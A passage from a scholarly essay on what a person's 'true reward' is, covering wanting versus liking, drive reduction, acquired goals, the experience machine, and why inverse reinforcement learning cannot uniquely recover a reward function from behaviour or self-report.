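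However, people can want things without enjoying them. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson trace the two to different brain systems. "Wanting", the pull of a reward or its cue, depends on large systems that use dopamine. "Liking", the pleasure of getting the reward, depends on smaller and more fragile systems that don't need dopamine. Berridge and Robinson think addiction is mainly excessive wanting. Ruth's coffee might make her crave a cigarette more each year, though she enjoys smoking no more than before.

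Some wanting doesn't seem to involve any conscious feeling. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes people addicted to cocaine who worked for infusions of it, and chose them over salt water, at doses too low to feel. In another experiment, researchers showed thirsty people happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. Those shown happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink than those shown neutral faces, and were willing to pay more for it. Angry faces had the opposite effect. Neither happy nor angry faces changed how people rated their own mood.

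These findings are hard for Shenhav to explain, since he treats feeling as part of experience, although he could class the choice of cocaine as a habit. They are easier for Carruthers, who allows pleasure to be unconscious. In his view, pleasure represents adaptive value and can misrepresent it, as it does with saccharin. But it is odd to call adaptive value a person's aim. A couple who use contraception don't think their pleasure has misled them, and reproductive success looks more like a designer's standard than one of their aims.

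Even if feelings drive every choice, it doesn't follow that they are what people aim at. A woman making her will may be moved to sign by the contentment she feels as she pictures her children living comfortably after her death. But she can't be aiming at a later feeling, since she won't be there to have one. Shenhav writes that people make decisions in order to optimise how they feel, which implies that feelings are the aim. His evidence that feelings accompany and guide decisions supports only the weaker claim that feelings drive choices.

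### Goals that people acquire

The woman making her will seems to aim at her children's comfort. Juechems and Summerfield would describe this as an acquired set point, and they extend Keramati and Gutkin's formula to such goals. People can be some distance from financial security or a career, just as they can be from full hydration, and reward is how much closer they have just moved. A student who decides to become a lawyer doesn't have to compare every possible future. She picks a goal, and passing an exam is rewarding because it brings her closer to it.

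Juechems and colleagues tested a related idea by asking people to stock a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Earnings depended on whichever animal the zoo had fewer of, so 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units. Participants tended to choose the animal they were short of, and activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with how far a choice restored the balance. But someone who only wanted money would also have balanced the zoo, so their choices don't show whether they valued balance itself. New York taxi drivers provide better evidence, because they tend to go home once they reach a day's target, even when customers are plentiful. A driver simply maximising income would work longer on good days.

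Molinaro and Collins (2023) go further in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, arguing that goals determine what counts as reward. A runner's satisfaction after a marathon depends on the time she was aiming for, and people can treat a neutral, unfamiliar outcome as a reward as soon as it fits their goal. This would explain why Eckstein's participants kept trying to earn points for hundreds of rounds even though their pay was fixed.

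But why did the student choose law? If she chose it for its reward, and reward is progress towards a goal, she must already have had another goal, and we can ask why she chose that one. Juechems and Summerfield admit that their argument becomes circular here and that they don't know how people set goals. Molinaro and Collins treat choosing a goal as one more choice based on value, and concede that this is also somewhat circular. De Font-Reaulx points out that learning a new final goal requires something to learn towards, which is what a final goal was supposed to provide.

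Rigoli proposes that people start with innate incentives and acquire others through processes that have no goal. One is imitation, in which a person comes to want what she sees someone else pursue. Ruth may have started smoking because a cousin she admired did. Another is conditioned reinforcement, in which something that regularly comes before a reward becomes worth having for its own sake.

To show that this happens, Rigoli cites a 2005 experiment by Parkinson and colleagues. Rats learned that a neutral signal came before sugar water. The researchers then gave them sugar water with a chemical that made them ill, so they no longer valued the sugar water. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the signal. Rigoli concludes that the signal had become an end in itself, because the rats no longer wanted what it had predicted.

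The temporal-difference rule could also explain the pressing. It stores a value for the signal, and making the rats ill from sugar doesn't change that value. A rat that cared only about food could therefore keep pressing for the signal because its stored value was still high. If the signal then came repeatedly without food, rats should gradually lose interest if only its stored value had kept them pressing, but keep working for it if it had become an end in itself.

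Even if this experiment doesn't settle the matter, Rigoli's answer stops the regress, because a child who copies her cousin's smoking needs no earlier goal that smoking would serve. But if he is right, a person's reward function depends on whom she happened to admire and what happened to come before her meals, and it may be different in ten years.

### Reward signals as evidence

De Font-Reaulx keeps the target fixed by separating it from the reward signal. On his view, which he calls evidentialism, the mind tries to obtain basic value, and reward signals are evidence about that value. He compares this to judging how far away a tree is. Light reaching the retina changes the brain's estimate of the distance, but the estimate is about the tree, not the retina.

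In his model, a quantity θ (theta), hidden from the agent, determines the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. The agent revises its beliefs about θ using observations, o, whose probabilities depend on θ and on what has just happened. Its estimates approach the true values as long as its assumptions about how θ produces observations are correct and the observations aren't systematically misleading. The textbook model is the special case in which the observation always equals the basic value.

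The agent doesn't need to reason about probabilities to learn this way. It can put the observation into the temporal-difference rule where the reward used to be:

δ = o + γV(s′) − V(s)

If the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state, the estimates still approach the true values, under the usual conditions for such learning, provided the signal is right on average:

E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ*(s, a, s′)

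Here E stands for the average and θ* for the true value of θ. Suppose eating an apple has a basic value of 1, and the signal is 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half. The errors cancel, so the estimate settles at 1. Now suppose the sweetener in a drink triggers a signal of 1 every time, but the drink has no food value, so we assume its basic value is 0. The estimate still rises to 1, and drinking more makes the agent more certain of this wrong value.

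More experience can't correct this error, but reflection might. Someone who reads the label can discount the sweetness, as she would discount the bent look of a stick in water. De Font-Reaulx argues that a rational agent would discount any artificially produced reward signal in the same way, and so would have no reason to seek one out.

This also fits what Keramati and Gutkin say about saccharin, and it lets a person's wants change while her ultimate goal stays the same. However, it leaves open what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx imagines a man, Kurt, who pursues holiness. Even if nothing is holy, we can explain everything Kurt does, because his mind represents some things as holier than others and he acts on those representations.

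This works as an account of Kurt's psychology, but it undermines the convergence result. If nothing is holy, his estimates have no true θ* to approach, and we can't say whether a signal is right on average. De Font-Reaulx suggests in *The Pursuit of Value* that evolution has probably tuned our minds to read reward signals in a way that steers us towards what is really good for us. That would give the estimates a true value to approach, but it requires a separate argument about what is good for people.

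### A lever that predicts salt

An experiment on rats casts some doubt on most of these candidates. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught rats that when a particular metal lever slid out of the wall, a tube would squirt water about three times as salty as the sea into their mouths. The rats learned to back away from the lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

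After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a state the rats had never been in. The next day the lever appeared without any salt water. The rats went straight to it and sniffed and nibbled it, although they had always found salt at that strength disgusting. They remained uninterested in a control lever that predicted nothing. Once their sodium had recovered, they were much less attracted to the salt lever.

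A learner with one stored value for the lever would have stayed away until it had tasted the salt again and found it pleasant. Keramati and Gutkin's formula can account for the change if the rat knows that the lever means salt. Suppose the sodium set point is 10, a squirt adds 3 units, and drive is again the square of the distance from the set point. The reward is then 0 − 9 = −9 for a rat at 10 and 25 − 4 = 21 for a rat at 5.

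The teaching signal seems to change in the same way. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the taste of salt normally slowed the firing of rats' dopamine cells. After sodium depletion, the same taste made them fire more strongly than sugar had.

But rats don't always adjust so quickly. Rigoli describes a 1992 experiment by Bernard Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Balleine then let some of them eat their fill. When pressing produced no food, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. They gave up only after pressing produced food again and they had tasted it while full. If they had been calculating reward from their present state, they would have stopped at once. The rats in the salt experiment never had to do anything to get the salt, so rats may immediately recalculate how attractive a cue is but have to learn from experience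 when a food is worth working for.

The salt result is also compatible with pleasure as the reward, as long as the rats could anticipate a pleasure they had never had. Before the lever withdrew, most of them made the tongue movements that rats make at pleasant tastes. Acquired goals can't explain the result, since the rats had no opportunity to acquire one. Evidentialism can explain it only with an extra assumption, because all the rats' evidence was that this salt water was bad. De Font-Reaulx could suppose that rats innately expect salt to be good when they lack sodium, but then their set points would explain most of the result.

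### A button in the brain

James Olds and Peter Milner discovered in 1954 that rats will also work for electrical stimulation of certain parts of the brain. Juechems and Summerfield count this among the findings that turned psychologists away from pure drive reduction, since the stimulation doesn't feed or warm the animal.

A few people have been able to stimulate their own brains through implanted electrodes. In 1972 the psychiatrist Robert Heath reported on a young man who did so as many as 1,500 times in three hours and protested when the researchers disconnected him. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with an electrode for chronic pain who stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger she used on the dial. At times she begged others to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back.

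Nativism predicts the button-pressing better than any rival. It explains the woman's pleas to have the device taken away less well, because someone who wanted only the signal would have no reason to make them. Her behaviour resembles Ruth's with the cigarettes, and it suggests that the signal controlled much of what she did but was not all she wanted.

The case is also a problem for de Font-Reaulx's comparison with optical illusions. Someone who knows that a stick only looks bent doesn't try to straighten it, but the woman knew where her sensations came from and kept turning the dial. In people, the process that learns from reward seems able to keep responding to a manufactured signal they know is false, even though a rational agent might ignore it. Two patients with unusual electrodes and serious medical histories can't show how common this is, though addiction suggests it isn't rare.

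### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a more sophisticated device, an experience machine that could give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great poem or loving someone and being loved in return. Once inside, you would not remember having plugged in. He asked whether you would enter it for the rest of your life. Philosophers mostly use the case to argue against the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly, but it also tests whether people aim at pleasure.

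Most people refuse to plug into the experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* cites an experiment by Dan Weijers in which 84% of participants didn't want to plug in, and another with a shorter version of the story in which 71% preferred reality. About a third of the refusals in Weijers's experiment ignored the terms of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. Without those participants, roughly 77% of the rest still refused.

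De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, questioned whether they refused because they value reality. He reversed the story, telling participants that they were already in a machine because of a mistake and could either stay or return to their real lives. The Chronicle of Higher Education gives the results:

| What participants learned about their real life | Chose reality |
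|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They were in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They were multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |

De Brigard's explanation is that people prefer the life they already have, whether or not it is real. This preference probably explains some of the refusals in Nozick's version. But it can't be the only reason for people's choices, since half of those offered a life in Monaco chose to leave the only life they knew.

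The results don't fit the idea that people maximise pleasure either. If they did, nearly everyone should have chosen life as a rich artist in Monaco, unless they doubted that they would enjoy it. The small number who chose prison shows that people care a great deal about what their experiences will be like, and that few value reality however bad it is. The even split over Monaco is easier to understand if people's rewards depend on their goals, as Molinaro and Collins argue, because leaving would have meant giving up every friendship and project they remembered.

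Weijers also asked 82 people what a stranger called Boris should do for his own good, and *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* reports that 54.5% chose the machine for him. This result is much more favourable to pleasure, but it concerns what people think is good for Boris, which may differ from what they pursue themselves.

A defender of pleasure can say that people refuse because the thought of plugging in distresses them now. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein similarly argued that the desire for pleasure lies behind preferences that seem to conflict with it. This supports Shenhav's claim that feelings about imagined situations guide our choices. But someone who refuses gives up a lifetime of pleasure to avoid a few minutes of distress. If her goal is pleasure, this is an enormous mistake, yet most people who refuse don't think so when someone points out the trade.

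Evidentialism explains why someone would refuse to enter the experience machine, because the machine's pleasures would be false evidence of achievement and love. It could explain equally well why someone would enter, by supposing that the person takes pleasant experience itself to have basic value. The experience machine can't count for or against evidentialism until someone specifies what basic value is.

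### Can learning change the aim?

If a person's true reward turned out to be bad, could she learn to want something better? Sripada argues that a reinforcement learner can't. Suppose an animal's reward function gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. The animal might choose grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know where the cheese is. But if it knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes, it will always choose the cheese. Experience can't teach it to prefer grapes, because the reward function defines success, and learning only improves the animal's success by that standard.

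He concludes that a reinforcement learner with a bad reward function isn't truly responsible for the bad things it does. The same would hold for people if they are reinforcement learners. Unlike the best-known arguments against moral responsibility, his doesn't depend on whether the past and the laws of nature determine our actions.

Sripada considers several possible solutions. Random choices would only make the agent less predictable. A higher-order reward function could select among ordinary ones, but it would itself be fixed. The agent might instead start with an abstract aim, such as doing whatever morality requires, and work out the details by reasoning. But an agent that started with the aim of serving its selfish interests could work out the same moral principles and have no motive to follow them.

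Sripada accepts that people come to care about new things. A boy may grow to love the Detroit Lions, a football team, because watching them means being with his father and friends and seeing great athletes. No gene specifies a love of the Lions, but Sripada thinks a fixed set of innate tendencies determines what a person can become attached to. He could explain most of Rigoli's acquired incentives the same way.

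Sripada's claim about learning is more convincing than his claim about responsibility. A kind woman who could never knowingly torture anyone seems to deserve credit for her kindness, even though she didn't choose it and can't unlearn it. Sripada would have to deny her that credit too, and many people would rather reject the principle than accept that conclusion.

Evidentialism seems to offer an escape, because an agent that learns about basic value could discover that grapes are better than its early signals suggested. Sripada discusses a similar idea, that agents who start with different aims might come to agree, just as Bayesian reasoners who start with different beliefs do when they see enough of the same evidence. He replies that this analogy wrongly pairs beliefs with aims. Beliefs correspond to the learner's estimates of value, which everyone agrees can change. The reward function corresponds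 to accuracy, the standard by which we judge beliefs, and evidence doesn't revise that standard.

De Font-Reaulx accepts that the ultimate target stays fixed. But if value exists independently of the agent, as he proposes in *The Pursuit of Value*, a person with bad aims is mistaken and might discover it. Whether she can depends on the assumptions she uses to interpret her reward signals. Suppose Tom and Adam both enjoy humiliating people. Tom's mind assigns some probability to such enjoyment being misleading, so his victims' distress can gradually change what he wants. Adam's mind assigns it a probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise. Tom can learn better aims, unlike Sripada's cheese-lover, but neither man chose the assumptions he started with.

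## Can the true reward be worked out from behaviour and self-report?

To find out Ruth's true reward, a researcher could watch what she does, look at her brain or ask her. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring a reward function from behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for the policy that maximises it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, suggested using it to teach a machine a skill by demonstration and to find out what a natural system is optimising.

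*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists have worked on much the same problem since the 1980s. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate what travellers care about, such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. Recommendations based on these estimates improved route quality by 16–24%. But those travellers had already decided where to go, and Ruth's true reward would have to explain why she goes anywhere.

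### Zero fits everything

Suppose for simplicity that the reward depends only on the state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives Ng and Russell's test for whether a policy is optimal. In every state s, the action the policy picks must lead to a next state at least as good, on average, as any other action a would:

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

P is the probability of each next state s′, and V is the value of that state under the observed policy. If the reward is zero everywhere, V is also zero everywhere, so both sides are zero and every policy passes. Ruth's behaviour passes because nothing else she could do would earn her more reward.

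The first methods excluded this solution by looking for the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. That is a sensible way to train a robot, but a person's true reward may make her choices only slightly better than the alternatives.

Other solutions are harder to exclude. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, considered what happens if we give each state an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the following "shaping" term to the reward:

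R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The best policy stays the same. To see why, add up the extra terms along a course of events s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, and discounting shrinks the final term to zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount.

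Let A be Ruth's flat and B her sister's house, with Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 10 and γ = 0.9. The shaping terms are then:

| Ruth's move | Shaping term |
|---|---|
| Goes from her flat to her sister's | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Goes back to her flat | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |
| Stays at her sister's | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |
| Stays in her flat | 0 |

The trip brings Ruth 9, but later losses cancel it. If she comes straight back, she loses 10 one step later, which is 9 when discounted to the start. If she stays at her sister's for good, she loses 1 at every step, and the discounted losses, 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + …, also add up to 9. Every plan that starts in the flat gains a total of zero from the shaping, so her best policy doesn't change.

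With the shaping, Ruth is thrilled to arrive at her sister's, slightly bored while she is there and hates leaving. She may have no feelings about any of this without the shaping, but she makes the same choices either way. Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that shaping and rescaling are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the optimal choices without further assumptions about the environment.

This ambiguity affects one of the main candidates for the true reward, Keramati and Gutkin's drop in drive (D). Rewarding an animal for relieving its thirst and penalising it for the thirst that remains differ only by a shaping term, with Φ = −D, and a change of scale. Both therefore have the same best policy, so we could not tell from any of the animal's choices whether its reward is relief or the absence of need.

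Watching an animal learn may not reveal its true reward. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial values include the potential. A baby's attraction to faces could therefore be a reward or an innate expectation of reward.

### What each kind of data leaves open

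If Ruth always took the best action, an observer would learn which actions are best but not by how much. Her mistakes are more informative. Many methods assume that people are "noisily rational", so that the probability of choosing an action a rises with its value Q(a):

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b))

The sum runs over all available actions b, and β describes how reliably the person picks the better action. With β = 1, someone who chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time values tea 1 unit more than coffee, and someone who chooses it 88% of the time values it 2 units more.

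Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what remains undetermined even with unlimited data:

| What the observer knows | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
| How often a noisily rational person takes each action | Shaping, and how an action's average reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
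| How often she prefers one whole course of events to another | Shaping that gives every starting point the same potential, and rewards for events she can never reach |
| How often she prefers one fragment of a course to another | Only rewards for impossible events |
| Her preferences among lotteries over whole courses | The same as for whole courses, plus the unit of measurement |

Comparisons of fragments work best because a fragment can be a single step or no steps. The observer can ask Ruth whether she would rather smoke one cigarette or have nothing happen, leaving aside everything that follows. She probably could not answer. If she has been trying to quit for years, she can hardly consider a cigarette apart from what it leads to.

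Behaviour can also leave open how reward is divided among outcomes. Suppose Ruth often visits a friend who is at home half the time. A visit might be worth 4 to her whether or not he is in, perhaps because she likes the walk, or it might be worth 8 if he is in and 0 if he is out. The average is 4 in both cases, so she would visit equally often. Then he retires and is always at home. A visit is now worth 4 on the first account and 8 on the second, and nothing she did before he retired shows which is right.

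Skalse and colleagues prove that if the data leave the division open, the inferred average reward could be anything for any action whose consequences have different probabilities in the new environment. They also note that most of these ambiguities are harmless to someone who only wants to compute the best policy for the original environment. The ambiguities are harder to dismiss for someone who wants to know what Ruth is after.

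Her beliefs are also unknown. She may smoke because she enjoys it very much, or because she thinks the risk of cancer is small. For a problem with 10 states and 3 actions, Rawat and Rust count 321 unknown numbers that describe the agent's rewards, beliefs and discount factor, but only 20 numbers that can be learned from complete knowledge of its behaviour.

Economists often close the gap by taking the discount factor as known, supposing that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, and fixing the reward for one action in each state. If the reward they fix is wrong, their other estimates will be wrong too, even though the model still fits the behaviour perfectly. Researchers can also assume the reward and infer the beliefs. In one study of professional tennis, they assumed that servers want to win the game, which seems safe, and used the serves to work out what the servers believed about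 their chances. We can't safely assume either Ruth's beliefs or her reward.

### Any reward at all

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how Ruth turns her reward into choices, whether she does so perfectly or with a known amount of noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a "planner" p, which takes a reward function and produces a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, haste, forgetfulness and bias. An observer who sees only the policy has to work out both R and p.

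Without assumptions about the planner, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof takes one line, since there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the behaviour regardless. Three pairs fit whatever Ruth does:

| Pair | Her reward | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
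| Anti-rational | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Follows fixed habits |

The rational pair uses the same all-purpose reward that would make a stone a maximiser. Its planner looks only one step ahead, which is enough because every later step will also bring Ruth the most reward she could get. In the anti-rational pair, Ruth hates cigarettes, her friends and her job, but pursues them all because her planner always chooses the action that brings her the least reward.

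Watching her in more environments can't rule these pairs out, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows what she would do in every situation. They also cite a result that, whatever someone does to help her, there is some possible reward function under which the outcome falls short of the best by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

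When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the anti-rational pair is less contrived than it looks, at least if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything Ruth would do is a million characters long. No pair that fits her can be much shorter, because applying its planner to its reward also reproduces her behaviour. The indifferent pair is hardly any longer than the program, since it uses the program as the planner and adds a reward of zero. The other two pairs need only a few extra lines, so all three are close to the minimum length.

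In the pair that most of us would recognise as Ruth, by contrast, she enjoys nicotine, loves her friends, wants to live and is short-sighted on Monday mornings. To describe her like this, we have to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how serious each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann think her behaviour doesn't contain enough information to do this. For example, experimenters have shifted what people would pay for goods by first making them think about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's rationality would have to quantify each such bias.

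People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued with participants about the Allais choices, some changed their minds about which answer was rational. A description of Ruth's mistakes would therefore depend partly on who wrote it.

Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the recognisable pair is more complex, and they could be wrong. If Ruth's brain kept her goals in one place and did its planning in another, the shortest program for her behaviour might contain the same division, and the recognisable pair might be the shortest of all. But the learning experiments suggest that the brain is less cleanly divided. Collins's participants relied on a mixture of working memory and habit, and the habits grew stronger whether or not they were useful.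 Ruth's habit of smoking after coffee could be something she wants or a fault in how she pursues what she wants, and the shortest program would have to include the habit without having to classify it as either.

Preferring the simplest pair has another problem, even if the conjecture is false. If we reverse the sign of Ruth's reward and have the planner reverse it back, Ruth hates her friends and sees them by mistake. This pair fits her behaviour equally well and is only a few characters longer. A strict enough preference for short programs would reject it, but a few extra characters are a strange reason to believe that Ruth loves her friends. The choice of pair could also depend on the programming language, since a language can be designed to make any pair the shortest.

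### Assumptions about the agent

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions concern what counts as rational and which rewards are likely.

The simplest such assumption is that people are noisily rational. It rules out the anti-rational and indifferent pairs, but it gives the wrong answer for Ruth. If she smokes on six mornings out of seven, the formula with β = 1 gives smoking an advantage of about 1.8 units over abstaining. Watching her for another year would only make the observer more certain of that advantage, even if she regretted every cigarette.

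An alternative is to assume particular biases. Owain Evans and colleagues have inferred people's preferences together with biases such as hyperbolic discounting. An observer who expects Ruth to discount steeply can explain both Sunday's resolution and Monday's cigarette with one set of rewards, and may conclude that she would be better off not smoking by her own standards. But he must first classify her impatience as a bias. Someone who thinks people do care more about today would treat the impatience as part of her reward and find nothing to correct.

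A third approach begins with tasks in which the reward is fairly obvious, such as a game people are trying to win. The observer learns how a person plans from her mistakes in those tasks, then uses that knowledge to interpret the rest of her behaviour. This is promising as long as she plans the same way elsewhere, but Ruth could be an excellent chess player and still plan badly when deciding whether to smoke.

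A roughly correct model of Ruth may still lead an observer to infer a badly wrong reward. Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how far behaviour may depart from each standard model before the inferences go wrong, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Skalse and Abate (2024) later found that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. This result doesn't show how wrong an observer would be about a typical person.

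The observer can also be wrong about Ruth's options. If he wrongly thinks the corner shop sells nicotine gum, he will infer that she prefers cigarettes to gum. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites earlier work showing that such errors are sometimes catastrophic.

### Changing the world, or the agent

More varied evidence helps an observer who has a good model of the agent. Rawat and Rust report a theorem by Cao and colleagues that an agent's behaviour in two environments can determine its rewards up to a constant, if the same action has sufficiently different consequences in each.

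Ruth's trips to her sister show why. In the framework Rawat and Rust use, a reward depends on the state and the action, whatever the action leads to, so the shaped reward gives her 9 for setting out from her flat and the unshaped one gives her 0. Both rewards predict the same behaviour when the road is open, but their predictions differ if it is closed and she always ends up back at home. If her true reward for setting out is 9, she will set out every day and never arrive. If it is 0, she has no reason to prefer setting out to staying in.

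The theorem doesn't determine whether an animal is rewarded for relief from thirst or penalised for being thirsty. Relief depends on both the state the animal starts in and the state it ends up in. The difference between rewarding relief and penalising thirst is a true shaping term, which leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment with the same discount factor.

However, Rawat and Rust also describe results showing that some predictions about new circumstances are the same for all the rewards that fit the old behaviour. For example, an economist could predict how many cigarettes people would buy after a tax rise without knowing their true rewards.

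A researcher can also change the agent instead of its surroundings. When Robinson and Berridge made rats short of sodium, the rats went straight to a lever associated with salt that they had always avoided. This is evidence that the rats now wanted salt, but only if we assume that rats approach what they want. An anti-rational rat, which approaches what it hates, would have done the same if it had come to hate salt.

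Some interventions on people may replace the reward they were meant to reveal. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a manipulative advertisement that gets people to buy a product, which leads a naive system to conclude that they really like it. We could describe such a customer as pursuing a new reward well or her old reward badly. Most of us would choose the second description if the advertiser had used drugs or surgery, but many of us would hesitate if the advertiser had used a clever slogan.

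### Looking inside

Two people can behave identically while pursuing opposite rewards, if they also reason differently. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a woman playing poker against a man she may be attracted to. She holds a full house, which loses only if he has the two remaining tens. He has been betting as if he had them, but she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that he is probably bluffing. Or she may want to please him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens.

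If we could read her thoughts as a computer program, we could check whether her decision used the cards or his manner. This would tell us what she wants, provided we understood what each part of the program stood for. We would have to work out which brain activity represents his manner and which represents winning, because brain activity isn't named the way variables in a program are.

Recent studies of mice have begun to compare inferred rewards with brain activity. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025) used recordings of mice exploring an arena without rewards in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Earlier researchers had measured dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum as the mice moved, and had divided the movements into short units such as grooming and sniffing. Wu and colleagues treated each unit as a state and the choice of the next unit as an action. They inferred from 159 sequences how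 rewarding each transition was for the mice, without using the dopamine measurements.

The inferred rewards had a correlation of around 0.3 with the average dopamine level, so they explained about 9% of its variation (0.3² = 0.09). That behaviour alone predicts any of this variation is remarkable, but 9% is far too little to identify the reward in the brain. Wu and colleagues' best model also inferred a spread of rewards for each transition that resembled the spread of dopamine levels. This is less impressive, because they had chosen a skewed family of distributions knowing that dopamine signals are skewed. And if dopamine carries prediction errors, as the usual theory holds, even a perfect match would have identified those errors rather than the reward. Wu and colleagues themselves say that they don't claim to recover a unique true reward.

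Other researchers judge an inferred reward by how well it predicts behaviour. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) describes ten thirsty mice that spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points. One end point supplied water, at most once every 90 seconds. A model in which the mice switched between three aims (finding water, going home and exploring) predicted their moves better than an earlier model, with an average log-likelihood of −0.65 against −0.73. If these are natural logarithms per move, the new model typically gave a mouse's actual next move a probability of 52%, against 48% for the earlier one.

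The researchers chose three aims partly because the labyrinth involved two obvious activities, getting water and going home, and partly because adding a fourth aim brought little improvement. So they partly assumed the number of aims. They could also have described each mouse as having a single reward function that depended on its thirst and the time since its last drink.

Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, found that mice hunting crickets also switched between a small number of aims. For mice learning a labyrinth, they inferred rewards that changed as the mice learned. Their models predicted actions left out of the fitting and generated long stretches of realistic behaviour. This is good evidence that the models capture regularities in what the mice do, but weaker evidence that the rewards themselves changed, since a mouse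 with one fixed reward would also behave differently once it had learned the labyrinth.

Researchers can check a method directly in simulation, because they know the reward. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes such tests on simulated agents before turning to mice. These tests can reveal that a method fails even when its assumptions hold. They can't show that mice satisfy those assumptions, and researchers don't know a mouse's true reward, so they can't check the method's answer against it.

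### Asking her

Unlike a mouse, Ruth can say what she wants. When she says she wants to quit smoking, she gives us evidence that no amount of watching her on Monday mornings would supply. But her words are also behaviour, and the anti-rational pair fits them as well as it fits her smoking. Treating them as a report of her aims is another normative assumption, which would be reasonable if people's reports were accurate where we can check them.

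Psychologists used to be pessimistic about this. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who judged four identical pairs of stockings in a row. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality. When asked whether its position could have affected their choice, nearly all said no.

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Adam Morris and colleagues found self-reports to be more accurate. Their participants chose repeatedly between options that differed in several respects, then reported how much each respect had mattered to them. These reports were often fairly close to the weights that best predicted their choices. The two findings are compatible. Someone choosing a flat knows that she is thinking about rent and location because she attends to them, but the shoppers weren't attending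 to the position of the stockings and so couldn't report its effect.

On this evidence, we should trust Ruth's account of why she chose her flat more than her account of why she lit a cigarette while on the telephone. But even if she reported exactly how much each factor counted, we would not know her true reward. She may know that rent counted twice as much as location without knowing what she wanted the money for. Morris and colleagues also judged her report against a model of her choices, so the comparison can't show whether the choices were mistakes.

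Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's reports about their values can change with the order of the questions, and that people tend to overlook their own biases. They see this as a reason not to treat a person's own view of her rationality as decisive.

Someone rationalises when she acts first and afterwards comes up with beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible. Ruth lights a cigarette automatically, then decides that she needed a break. In *Rationalization is rational* (2020), the Harvard psychologist Fiery Cushman argues that this is often useful, although we usually regard it as self-deception. His reason is that habits, instincts and social customs contain information that conscious planning can't use directly. A cook who always scrubs the board after cutting chicken, because his mother did, may conclude that he wants to avoid something harmful in raw chicken.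 He can then apply this to knives and sinks, which the habit didn't cover.

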